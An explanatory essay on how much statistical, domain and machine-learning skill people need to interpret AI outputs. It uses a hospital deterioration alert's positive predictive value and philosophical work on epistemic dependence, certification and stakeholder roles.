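# How much technical skill a user needs to interpret an AI system's output: layered explanation and trust through certification

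## What does it take to interpret an AI system's output?

People act on the estimates, classifications and recommendations of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A nurse gets a warning about a patient, a loan officer a credit score, and a pilot a suggested change of route. Most of these people could not say how the system works, and there is a long-running disagreement about whether they need to. One view is that anyone who uses an output must be able to make sense of it. Another is that most people can leave this to institutions that test and certify the system, much as airline passengers fly without knowing aerodynamics. The disagreement is hard to settle while people use "understanding an output" to mean several different things.

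It also matters whose understanding is at issue. A user works with the system's output, and an affected person is someone about whom or for whom the user does that work. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) illustrates the roles with a prescription. An AI system outputs a recommendation of 30 mg of penicillin, and the doctor, who is the user, decides on 50 mg instead. The affected person is the patient, who may never see the screen. Sometimes one person fills both roles, as when somebody types their own symptoms into a symptom checker.

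### Three things people mean by "understand"

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) describes a hospital alert that flags patients who are likely to deteriorate. The system estimates whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It feeds vital signs, laboratory values, demographics and staff documentation into gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Someone who knows this understands roughly how the model computes its estimate.

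Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, separates descriptions of how a whole system behaves from reasons for one specific output. For example, the reason an alert flagged Mrs Jones this morning might be that her breathing rate went up overnight and a blood value looks bad. Both count as explanation, which is information given to a person about why a system produced an output or how it generally behaves. The guide also acknowledges that even a system's developers may not know precisely how it works.

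The nurse also has to judge from the flag how likely it is that Mrs Jones is really getting worse, and whether that is likely enough to call a doctor. To interpret an output is to work out what it means for the decision at hand and how far to rely on it.

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues from experimental psychology that explanation and interpretation are different mental processes. In one example, a car's "check engine" light comes on. The explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

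A second example is a system that advises against antibiotics for a sore throat. An explanation would show how the model's coefficients are multiplied by the patient's symptoms to give a 5–10% chance of a bacterial illness. An interpretation would be that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, might cause side effects and could add to resistance. A doctor can act on that interpretation or overrule it, for instance because this patient is especially prone to bacterial infection.

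NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) makes a similar distinction, but groups the "why" of a decision with its meaning for the user. The hospital alert is a reason to separate them. A nurse may know that breathing rate triggered the alert without knowing whether such alerts are right one time in two or one time in twenty. Another nurse may know how often the alerts are right but not what triggered this one.

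The vocabulary in this field is confusing. Researchers who study the insides of models often call their work "interpretability". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, is mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the analysis of a system's internal mechanisms to help theorists explain what it is doing. A person could be very good at this analysis and still not know how to act on a system's output in a particular case, such as that of Mrs Jones.

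### The hospital alert in numbers

Suppose the alert covers 10,000 patients, of whom 2% will deteriorate. It flags 80% of the patients who deteriorate (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of those who stay stable (its specificity). The alert therefore flags 160 of the 200 patients who deteriorate, and wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 who stay stable.

| | Deteriorate | Stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
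| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged patient deteriorates is therefore 160 / 1,140, or about 14%. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value. With *p* for the base rate (the share of all patients who deteriorate), the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

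Here that is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), which again gives 14%.

Six in seven flags are false alarms, even though the system is 80% sensitive and 90% specific. Stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 49 to 1, so a 10% error rate among stable patients produces far more false alarms than true ones. The flag is still informative, because a flagged patient has a 14% risk of deteriorating, compared with 2% for patients overall and about 0.45% for those without a flag.

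On a ward of sicker patients, where 10% deteriorate, a flag from the same, unchanged model is right 47% of the time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites breast-cancer screening as an example with a lower base rate. Only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 7% of those with a positive mammogram have it. The tendency to give too little weight to such background figures is called base rate neglect.

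Are these numbers unfairly pessimistic? Not by the standard of real alerts. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six deterioration scores across 362,926 hospital stays, 4.6% of which ended in death on the ward or included a transfer from ward to intensive care. At a moderate alarm threshold, between 6.3% and 17.3% of flagged readings came before such an event within 24 hours. (The true usefulness may be a little higher. Rapid-response nurses at four of the seven hospital sites were getting alerts, and a patient whom prompt care kept out of intensive care would count as a false alarm.)

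Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alerts when the condition it looks for is rare. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* (2026), a guide for radiologists, describes a tool that looks for lung clots in routine scans of cancer patients, with sensitivity and specificity both above 97%. Only 36 of its 104 alerts were real, because just 1.3% of the patients had a clot. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) finds that 40–50% of alerts for bleeding inside the skull are false among unselected emergency patients, and that an alert is much more likely to be correct in groups where over a third of patients have a bleed.

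To read the flag correctly, the nurse needed either the ward's base rate and the two error rates, or just the 14% figure. The nurse also needed clinical knowledge to judge whether Mrs Jones had a harmless reason for breathing fast, how much work a check would take, and how bad a missed deterioration would be. A 14% risk may justify checking on a patient but not moving her to intensive care.

Users don't need to understand neural networks to interpret an AI system's output. A nurse who wrongly believed that eCARTv5 was a neural network would read its flags just as well. The comparison by Edelson and colleagues also included the National Early Warning Score, which staff can add up without a computer. Anyone can see exactly how it works, but the scoring sheet doesn't show how often its flags are right. Finding that 9.5% were right at the moderate threshold required counting what happened to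 the patients.

### Which skills are involved

"Technical skill" usually suggests knowledge of machine learning, including how developers train models, what architectures they use, and how training data shapes behaviour. Interpreting the alert also requires statistical reasoning and knowledge of the field of use, in this case medicine. People can have any one of these without the others.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to ranking people on a single scale from novice to expert. They separate knowledge of machine learning, of the "data domain" (the field the data come from) and of the wider social setting. Within each, they distinguish textbook theory, practice with tools, and personal experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) likewise separates knowledge of the field from "AI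 literacy", meaning familiarity with AI tools and the ability to prompt them and assess their answers. It notes that researchers know little about how the two combine.

Interpreting an AI system's output takes statistical reasoning, a skill that is easy to overlook because professionals seem to have it already. Physicians know which figures to ask for, but using them is harder. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), physicians wanted to judge AI systems by error rates, false positives and negative predictive value. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023), Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues gave 681 medical students and doctors the sensitivity and specificity of a COVID-19 test and asked how likely a person with a positive result was to have the disease. Only 15% of participants came within five percentage points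 of the right answer, 26%. Another 38% gave roughly the test's sensitivity, 90%. Median confidence was 80 out of 100. About three quarters of those who answered a separate question on the definition of positive predictive value chose the correct one, so the errors were mostly not due to misunderstanding the term.

People interpret counts more accurately than percentages, but most still get the answer wrong. In the same survey, 21% succeeded with counts and 9% with percentages. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) gave 329 medical and psychology students a problem much like the hospital alert. In it, 10 people in 1,000 have a virus, and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 who don't have it. When the numbers were presented this way, 36% correctly answered that 8 of the 103 people who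 test positive have the virus.

These studies asked people to do a calculation, but a nurse does not need to do one if the screen states that about one in seven flagged patients deteriorates. Someone still has to calculate that figure for the ward and update it when the mix of patients changes. Whoever sets up the system can therefore supply part of the statistical skill the user would otherwise need, but it is much harder for them to supply the clinical judgement about what to do with a one-in-seven risk.

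Machine-learning knowledge matters most to the people who build and repair the system. Broniatowski expects detailed explanations of the mechanism to confuse users who know their field but not machine learning. Similarly, a developer without medical knowledge can check that a model meets an accuracy target without understanding what that target means for patients.

### Trust, reliance and certification

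Trust is how far people rely on a system, or are willing to, while trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that trust. NIST's list of what makes a system trustworthy includes safety, security, fairness and privacy, with validity and reliability as the base for the rest. Trust doesn't always match trustworthiness, since people may trust a bad system or ignore a good one.

Researchers often also separate the attitude from the behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for what people do with the advice, and points out that a person may have to rely on a system they don't much trust. Designers want appropriate reliance, which means following a system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

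The definition fits some systems better than others. Nobody can tell at a glance which 160 of the 1,140 flags are right. It makes sense to follow nearly all of them if "following" a flag means checking the patient, but few without further evidence if it means sending the patient to intensive care. So for any claim about reliance, it is worth asking which action the person was relying on the output for.

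Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, or to miss what the system does not flag. On the ward, a nurse who has stopped looking closely at unflagged patients will be late to notice the 40 of them who deteriorate.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe or fit for a stated use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the safety justification for an advanced AI system as claims, argument and evidence that it is safe to deploy. Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements.

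The nearest equivalent to a certificate for hospital alerts in the United States is clearance by the Food and Drug Administration. When Edelson and colleagues wrote in 2024, the agency had cleared two general early warning scores, eCARTv5 and the Rothman Index. It had not formally vetted the Epic Deterioration Index, which was the most widely available and had the lowest predictive values of the six scores.

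### Three positions

One position is that users must be able to interpret the outputs they act on. The European Union's AI Act leans toward this position for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a form that enables its human overseers "to correctly interpret" its output, to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the output when they see fit. This doesn't require anyone to know how the model computes. Some versions of this position also require users to know the reasons for an output. Aviation Today's *Global Avionics Round-Up from Aircraft Value News (AVN)* holds that pilots don't need the mathematical detail but do need to know why a system made a recommendation.

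The rival position is that certification by a competent institution can stand in for the user's own understanding. Communications of the ACM's *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* retells a dilemma from 2018, in which Cassie Kozyrkov, then chief decision scientist at Google, asked which of two spaceships you would board. The first comes with exact equations for how it works but has never flown. Nobody knows how the second one flies, but it has passed extensive tests and flown successfully for years. The article gives no answer. People who choose the tested ship accept a track record in place of an explanation, and certification adds an institution that checks the record for everyone. On this view, a patient on the ward doesn't need to know the 14%, as long as a competent assessor has examined the alert and the hospital uses it as intended.

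A third position is that the answer depends on a person's role. Suresh and colleagues describe a medical decision tool used by physicians, who must reconcile its output with their own clinical expectations and justify the recommendation to patients. The patients need some confidence that the recommendation is valid, and may want to explain it to their families. Developers need to monitor the tool's performance and find improvements. Demanding the same understanding from all of them would be odd. Yet Suresh and colleagues also think that role alone is too coarse a guide, because a job title is weak evidence of what a person knows, and because a person's needs change with experience of the system even if their job doesn't.

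## Can it be reasonable to rely on a system one does not understand?

People often rely on things they could not explain, and others rarely think them foolish for it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) tried to work out what makes this reasonable. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, without having the evidence for either. Hardwig was unlikely ever to get the evidence for relativity, having struggled badly with first-year calculus.

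Suppose an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a claim *p*, and a layperson, B, has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, based on evidence suggesting that A has done the kind of inquiry needed to find out whether *p* is true. Hardwig thinks this is enough to make B's belief in *p* rational, even if B could not do the inquiry, judge its quality or follow A's reasoning. If people could rationally believe only what they had checked, there would be a strange result: the more a society found out, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

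Experts also rely on each other's work without fully understanding it. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig concludes that laypeople may raise objections but must let experts decide whether the objections are any good. A layperson can still reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig admits that when experts disagree, the layperson has to suspend judgement or pick a side on some basis that isn't rational.

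Relying on an AI system differs from relying on a human expert. A consultant who says that Mrs Jones is getting worse has reasons that concern Mrs Jones. When a hospital alert flags her, perhaps nobody has considered her case yet. The people who tested the alert base their trust in it on how often its flags turn out right across thousands of patients. A nurse who defers to them learns that the alert has a good record, which is not quite the same as learning that Mrs Jones is in danger.

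*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. If that is right, any trust has to go to the people around the system.

### Trusting the rules rather than the system

Knowles and Richards (2021) point out in *The Sanction of Authority* that most people do not choose AI systems. Banks, employers and websites use the systems on them, often without their knowledge, so the public cannot discipline the makers by refusing to buy.

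The usual account of trust comes from research on colleagues. One person judges whether the other is able, honest and well-meaning, decides whether to take the risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards find that the public faces obstacles at every stage. Most people lack the expertise to assess an AI system, have no means of monitoring it, and often don't know the risks. They also have little to decide, because they can't opt out.

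Better education would only partly reduce people's need to rely on systems they do not understand. A machine-learning researcher could perhaps assess one credit-scoring system, given access and a few weeks, but not every system that affects their life.

People can judge the rules and enforcement around a system they do not understand. Knowles and Richards draw on sociologists who study how people in large societies trust strangers such as doctors. People recognise certain signs, like the white coat. They see that doctors have norms, that breaking them has consequences, and that somebody has the power to enforce them. If offenders go unpunished, the norms lose their force. Trust in AI would likewise be confidence that rules and enforcement push organisations to build decent systems, rather than confidence in the organisations themselves.

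Knowles and Richards want developers to document their systems in a form that outside auditors can use, and they want regulators with legal power to act on what the auditors find. Decisions about particular systems would build up into something like case law. Members of the public would only need to know that competent people read the documents and can take a bad system out of use.

Knowles and Richards argue that explanations of how a system works have no direct role in public trust. They even expect such explanations to do harm, by implying that people ought to vet the systems themselves. But they think auditors do need explanations, and they would not let a system take part in decisions if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how it reaches them.

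Knowles and Richards make a theoretical argument and do not test whether public explanations erode trust. Their argument also has little bearing on the nurse, who works with one known system on every shift and can see what becomes of the patients it flags. They think the public has good reason *not* to trust AI until working regulation exists, and in 2021 they thought most of it had yet to be built. Anyone who uses their argument to defend relying on a particular system therefore has to show that somebody is enforcing the rules.

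### Accuracy before explanation

Medical writers have argued that users, too, can reasonably depend on systems they don't understand. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) discusses the best-known version of this argument, which the philosopher Alex John London published in 2019. London holds that doctors should care more about a system's accuracy than about whether anyone can explain it, because medicine has always worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood.

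Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If hospitals choose a less accurate model because they can follow its reasoning, some patients will get a worse diagnosis. This is why a general preference for interpretable models has been called a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box (a system whose inner workings people cannot follow). Their preference matters because even a very accurate alert doesn't help patients if nurses ignore it.

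But what counts as showing that a system is accurate? Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer with a theory called computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Evidence of its reliability would come from:

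- comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data;
- checking that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model;
- the history of successful and failed uses of such methods;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against explanation as the alternative. Engineers often explain a black box by building a second program that describes what the first is doing. The user then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. Explaining that program too would raise the same question.

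However, the relation between Durán and Jongsma's theory and transparency is somewhat unclear. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that they elsewhere call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma present the theory as a genuine alternative to transparency that does not require opening the algorithm.

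Durán and Jongsma are clear that believing a result does not settle what to do about it. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups accept the output and are trying to be safe. Durán and Jongsma therefore expect the doctor to be able to judge the quality of the input data and whether an output is reasonable, but not to be a programmer.

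### How does a layperson know whom to believe?

This means users must judge the people who vouch for a system instead of the system itself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could do that when two experts disagree. The novice can listen to their arguments, check their credentials and track records, look for bias, or count how many other experts agree with each.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't tell whether the premises are true. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that may be a good sign for the first, but a well-coached speaker can do the same. Evidence of bias is easier to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

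Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Let *H* be the claim that a system is safe. When assessor X approves the system, a novice should multiply the odds of *H* by

P(X approves | *H*) / P(X approves | not *H*)

and when assessor Y approves it too, by a further

P(Y approves | X approves, *H*) / P(Y approves | X approves, not *H*)

Suppose evaluator X approves 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. X is then three times as likely to approve a safe system as an unsafe one, so a novice who started at even odds should be 75% confident that a system is safe once X approves it. If evaluator Y has the same error rates, works independently and also approves the system, the novice's confidence should rise to 90%. If Y copies X, it should stay at 75%, no matter how many others copy X too. This fits with *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, in which Dellsén argues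 that thinking for oneself remains a good ideal for experts even if it is a bad one for everybody else.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date will be able to see whether one happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about eclipses, and a novice can recognize this without learning astronomy. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others.

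The hospital alert does well by this test, because staff know within 24 hours whether the patient got worse. Users of other systems never get this feedback. A lender does not find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Véliz and colleagues argue that if a system leads surgeons to remove tumours that would never have caused harm, the patients recover and nobody can tell that the operations were unnecessary. They think only randomised trials would reveal this.

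In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that more trust is a silly aim, since people should trust only the trustworthy. To do that, they have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. A general feeling that somebody regulates AI would not be enough to make that judgment about a particular system.

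Knowles and Richards could reply that visible enforcement is just the sort of evidence O'Neill asks for. Theunissen and Browning offer something more specific, at least for professionals. They want developers to give doctors an "institutional explanation", covering what the system is for, whom it suits, how clinicians shaped it and who will keep checking it. Patients sign consent forms, they note (following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum), because they already trust medicine and its long training, licensing and peer oversight. The form does not create that trust, and an accuracy score won't create it either. It is a sensible proposal, but a dishonest developer can also write a reassuring account, so somebody independent still has to check it. (Certifying bodies can fail at this as well.)

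### Must anyone give up understanding?

According to Theunissen and Browning, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an interpretable model could in principle replace any inexplicable one without losing accuracy. Rudin's favourite example is COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS does. If such replacements are generally possible, there is no excuse for using a black box in high-stakes decisions.

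Rudin, like Durán and Jongsma, distrusts explanations that engineers add after building a model. The philosopher Boris Babic, on a panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, compared such explanations to a court clerk saying that a judge denied parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. Rudin infers that developers should build models that need no such explanation, while Durán and Jongsma infer that users should look at a system's track record.

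Rudin's argument applies better to some kinds of data than others. A few simple rules can make good predictions from a table of ages and convictions. At the same panel, the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez said that images and sound depend on complicated relations that are hard to summarise, and that complex models can be more accurate there. Understanding a model also doesn't reveal its error rate. For example, someone can calculate the National Early Warning Score by hand without knowing how often it is wrong.

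Seeing how a model reaches its predictions can reveal problems that an accuracy test misses. Theunissen and Browning recall a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger, even though the model would have tested as accurate on the same records. Doctors could spot the problem once they saw how the model treated asthma.

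Defenders of accuracy say that the hospital would be using the model for a task nobody had tested it on. The model predicts who dies given normal care, but the hospital wants to know who would die without that care. I think this explains the error correctly, but somebody has to notice that the two tasks differ, and in this case the people who noticed could see inside a model and knew about asthma. This is a good reason for assessors to look inside models, but a weaker one for every nurse to do so.

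Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher, defends explanation on different grounds in *The Right to Explanation*. She argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. They need to know the rules beforehand so that they can plan, and what happened afterwards so that they can contest a mistake or an unfair rule. If a bank refuses someone a loan, a certificate that its system is 95% accurate does not help the applicant decide whether to pay off a credit card before reapplying, or discover that the bank has confused them with someone who has the same name.

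Knowles and Richards agree that people should be able to challenge AI systems, and they welcome lawsuits. They think challengers mostly need to know who judged the system good enough and why, which a description of its workings leaves out. That answers part of the objection. An applicant suing over an unfair policy needs those documents, but one who wants to fix a wrong address needs to know that the address mattered. Neither needs much technical skill. (Whether the law entitles them to an explanation is a separate question.)

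Véliz and colleagues raise a similar worry about a black box that recommends chemotherapy. The recommendation may include a judgement the patient can't see about how much pain a longer life is worth. Durán and Jongsma propose that such systems rank several suitable treatments, and that doctors or the system add the risks, so that patient and doctor can choose. This would help, but the ranking could hide the same value judgement.

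### When does the single case matter?

Computational reliabilism does not rule out errors in individual cases, as its defenders openly acknowledge. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors and misclassifications as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. If one of those errors wrongly linked a defendant to a crime, the court could not tell from the algorithm's overall reliability that this result was wrong.

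Part of the gap comes from using the wrong average. Imagine a skin-cancer system that is right for 96% of 9,000 light-skinned patients and 70% of 1,000 dark-skinned ones. Its overall accuracy is 93.4%, which greatly overstates its accuracy for dark-skinned patients. An average can also fail to hold in a new setting or go out of date. Theunissen and Browning report that Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred photographs but did far worse on the blurry and badly lit ones that nurses took in real clinics. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that correctly links a postcode with severe cancer because of a toxic factory, and continues to do so after the factory closes. Assessors can deal with much of this by testing on the kinds of people the system will be used for, reporting results by group and repeating the tests.

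Some uncertainty remains even with the right average, since a 14% risk doesn't tell the nurse whether Mrs Jones is one of the 14%. Whether this matters depends on what the nurse could do with more information. Let *r* be the chance that the output is right, *b* the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and *c* the harm of acting on it if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when

*r* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

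Suppose a bedside check is worthwhile above a 3% risk, and a move to intensive care above 40%. Now let an experienced nurse look at all 1,140 flagged patients and judge who seems unwell, with these invented results:

| Nurse's impression | Flagged patients | Deteriorate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems unwell | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Seems well | 940 | 50 | 5% |
| All flagged | 1,140 | 160 | 14% |

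For the bedside check, the average was all the nurse needed, because both groups are above 3% and every flagged patient should get a check whatever the nurse's impression. For intensive care, the average gives the wrong answer for 200 patients. Going by the average of 14%, the nurse would move nobody, but the extra information puts one group well above the threshold. So the difference between the average and the individual case matters when someone could get information that would change the decision. Otherwise, following the average is the best anyone can do.

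The extra information need not be an explanation. Here it comes from looking at the patient, but it could also come from a second test, or from the system itself if it attaches a measure of uncertainty to each output. Durán and Jongsma accept such measures as further evidence of reliability, but not as sufficient on their own. Somebody also has to check the measures, for instance by testing whether about 60% of the patients given a 60% risk of deteriorating actually deteriorate.

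A hospital manager choosing between two alerts can mostly rely on average performance, because the choice covers thousands of patients and some errors have to be accepted. Averages are not enough for a loan applicant, who may be the only person who knows that the file is wrong. An airline passenger can't act on a fault in mid-flight, so knowing more about the autopilot would change nothing, but the passenger's reliance makes sense partly because the pilots can act. Similarly, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explanations.

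## Who needs to know what about an AI system?

A hospital manager, a loan applicant and an airline passenger need different information about an AI system because they can do different things with it. Several groups of researchers have listed the kinds of people who need this information, so that whoever writes an explanation knows who will read it. The lists overlap a good deal, but some sort people by their job, others by what they know or by what they want to find out.

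### Sorting by role

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguish six roles:

- creators, who build or own the system;
- operators, who give it inputs and receive its outputs;
- executors, who make decisions using those outputs;
- decision-subjects, whom the decisions affect;
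- data-subjects, whose personal data went into training it;
- examiners, who audit it or investigate it after something goes wrong.

Operators and executors are separate roles because the person at the keyboard often isn't the one who makes the decision. A bank employee who enters a loan application and reads out the result may have no say in it, because more senior staff have decided which scores lead to a refusal. The employee needs to enter the right data, while the senior staff need to know how many people with a given score fail to repay.

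The executor can be hard to identify in medicine, and Tomsett and colleagues report disagreeing about who it is when a system recommends a treatment. The doctor acts on the recommendation and is responsible for doing so, but the patient makes the final decision, unless the patient is a child or otherwise unable to decide.

Data-subjects, such as the former patients whose records trained a hospital alert, are easy to forget. They may not know that the alert exists, and the reasons for Mrs Jones's flag are no use to them. They may want to know what happens if they ask the hospital to delete their data, which depends on the type of model. A nearest-neighbour model changes at once, because it works by comparing each new case with the most similar stored ones, but a neural network keeps what it learned until somebody retrains it.

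*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes five groups: users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers. A deployer decides to bring a system into an organisation, like a hospital manager who buys an alert system. Deployers are not a separate role among the six above.

Langer and colleagues also compiled, from more than 100 publications, a list of 29 things that explanations are supposed to help people get. The most popular is well-placed trust. Of the sources they list for it, 67 contain untested claims that explanations help. Another 11 report tests, of which two found clear support, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. Langer and colleagues often had to use common sense to work out which group wanted what, so their list is a better guide to what researchers in 2021 thought people wanted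 than to what people actually wanted.

A system having a good property is different from a person being able to tell that it does. An explanation might show a regulator that an alert for deteriorating patients misses more of them in one ethnic group than in another. The regulator has learned something important, but the alert won't be any fairer until somebody fixes it.

### Why a role is a poor guide to skill

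Suresh and colleagues object that lists of roles mix up what a person knows with what a person needs. An auditor may need the same case-by-case detail as a developer without knowing much machine learning. Some lists include the role of model "consumer", which covers both a doctor and a patient.

They therefore classify needs separately from the people who have them, at three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives: improving the model, checking that it complies with rules, deciding how to act on an output, justifying that action, finding out how one's data is used, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. The bottom level consists of immediate tasks, such as judging how reliable one particular output is. The same task can serve several objectives. A nurse deciding at 3 a.m. whether to wake a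 doctor needs to judge whether Mrs Jones's flag is reliable, and a lawyer may need to judge the same flag two years later.

Researchers usually treat finding a model's mistakes as a job for developers, but ward staff may notice a mistake first because they have to deal with its consequences. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians asked for an introduction to AI. These clinicians already knew from other medical technology that the outputs would be imperfect, and they could suggest cases to test.

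Job titles can also make people look more skilled than they are, as Lakhlifi and colleagues' survey of doctors and medical students suggests. A nurse who has seen a thousand of the system's alerts on one ward may interpret the next one better than a newly arrived doctor.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) try to take account of this in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*. They warn against relying on professional titles, and rate developers, operators, validators (such as auditors) and subjects on knowledge of the field, technical knowledge and goals. But everyone in a group still gets the same ratings. Doctors and bankers get "high" for their field and "low" for technical knowledge, while patients and customers get "low" for both. Those ratings may be right on average, but they would be badly wrong for a cardiologist in hospital as a patient, or somebody who has managed their own diabetes for thirty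 years.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts users by their competence in AI into three groups: data scientists, data analysts and experts in the field of use. The paper is most interesting on what happens when one group hands its work to another. An engineer gives a manager a ranked list of the variables that most influenced a model and thinks this is enough explanation. The manager wants to know why one variable outranks another, what would happen if someone intervened, and whether the data hold up in all conditions. Both people are good at their jobs, but the ranking answers none of these questions.

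*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) proposes different explanations of language models for different users. A doctor gets a clear rationale and a sign of uncertainty, while a patient gets an account in everyday terms. The paper groups a system's owner, regulator and auditor together because all three need logs and reproducible justifications. However, the owner of a failing system may hope to find something different in those logs than the regulator or auditor does.

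A person's need for explanation can change even within one job. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed air traffic controllers to imagine an AI system that detects a conflict between aircraft and proposes a solution, then went through 11 purposes an explanation might serve with them. All eight wanted an explanation for writing a report, and seven wanted one for telling a supervisor why they had acted. Six wanted one for learning from the system, or for seeing why it had treated two similar situations differently. The controllers were less likely to want an explanation when the advice matched their own assessment.

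Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, heard something similar from four experienced pilots, who wanted reasons especially when a suggestion differed from what they expected. These groups were small and had mostly not used the systems they discussed. Still, their answers are a good reason to consider the decision a person faces before considering their job.

### Explanations during use and afterwards

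EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, divides explanations by when people need them. Operational explainability helps end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, while they work. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who need to understand the design in more detail.

Under EASA's guidance of March 2024, a company seeking approval should list everyone other than end users who will need explanations, along with their responsibilities and expected expertise. This seems a sensible way to deal with the problem of job titles, because it puts the company's assumptions about skill in writing, where others can dispute them.

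EASA expects explanations of a whole model to serve people involved in development or in looking back at what happened. Explanations of one output may help anybody, since they can be simple enough for people who are not AI experts. The system should also indicate how confident it is in its output, and monitor whether its inputs stay within its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions within which it is meant to work. (How a company tests the model is a separate matter.)

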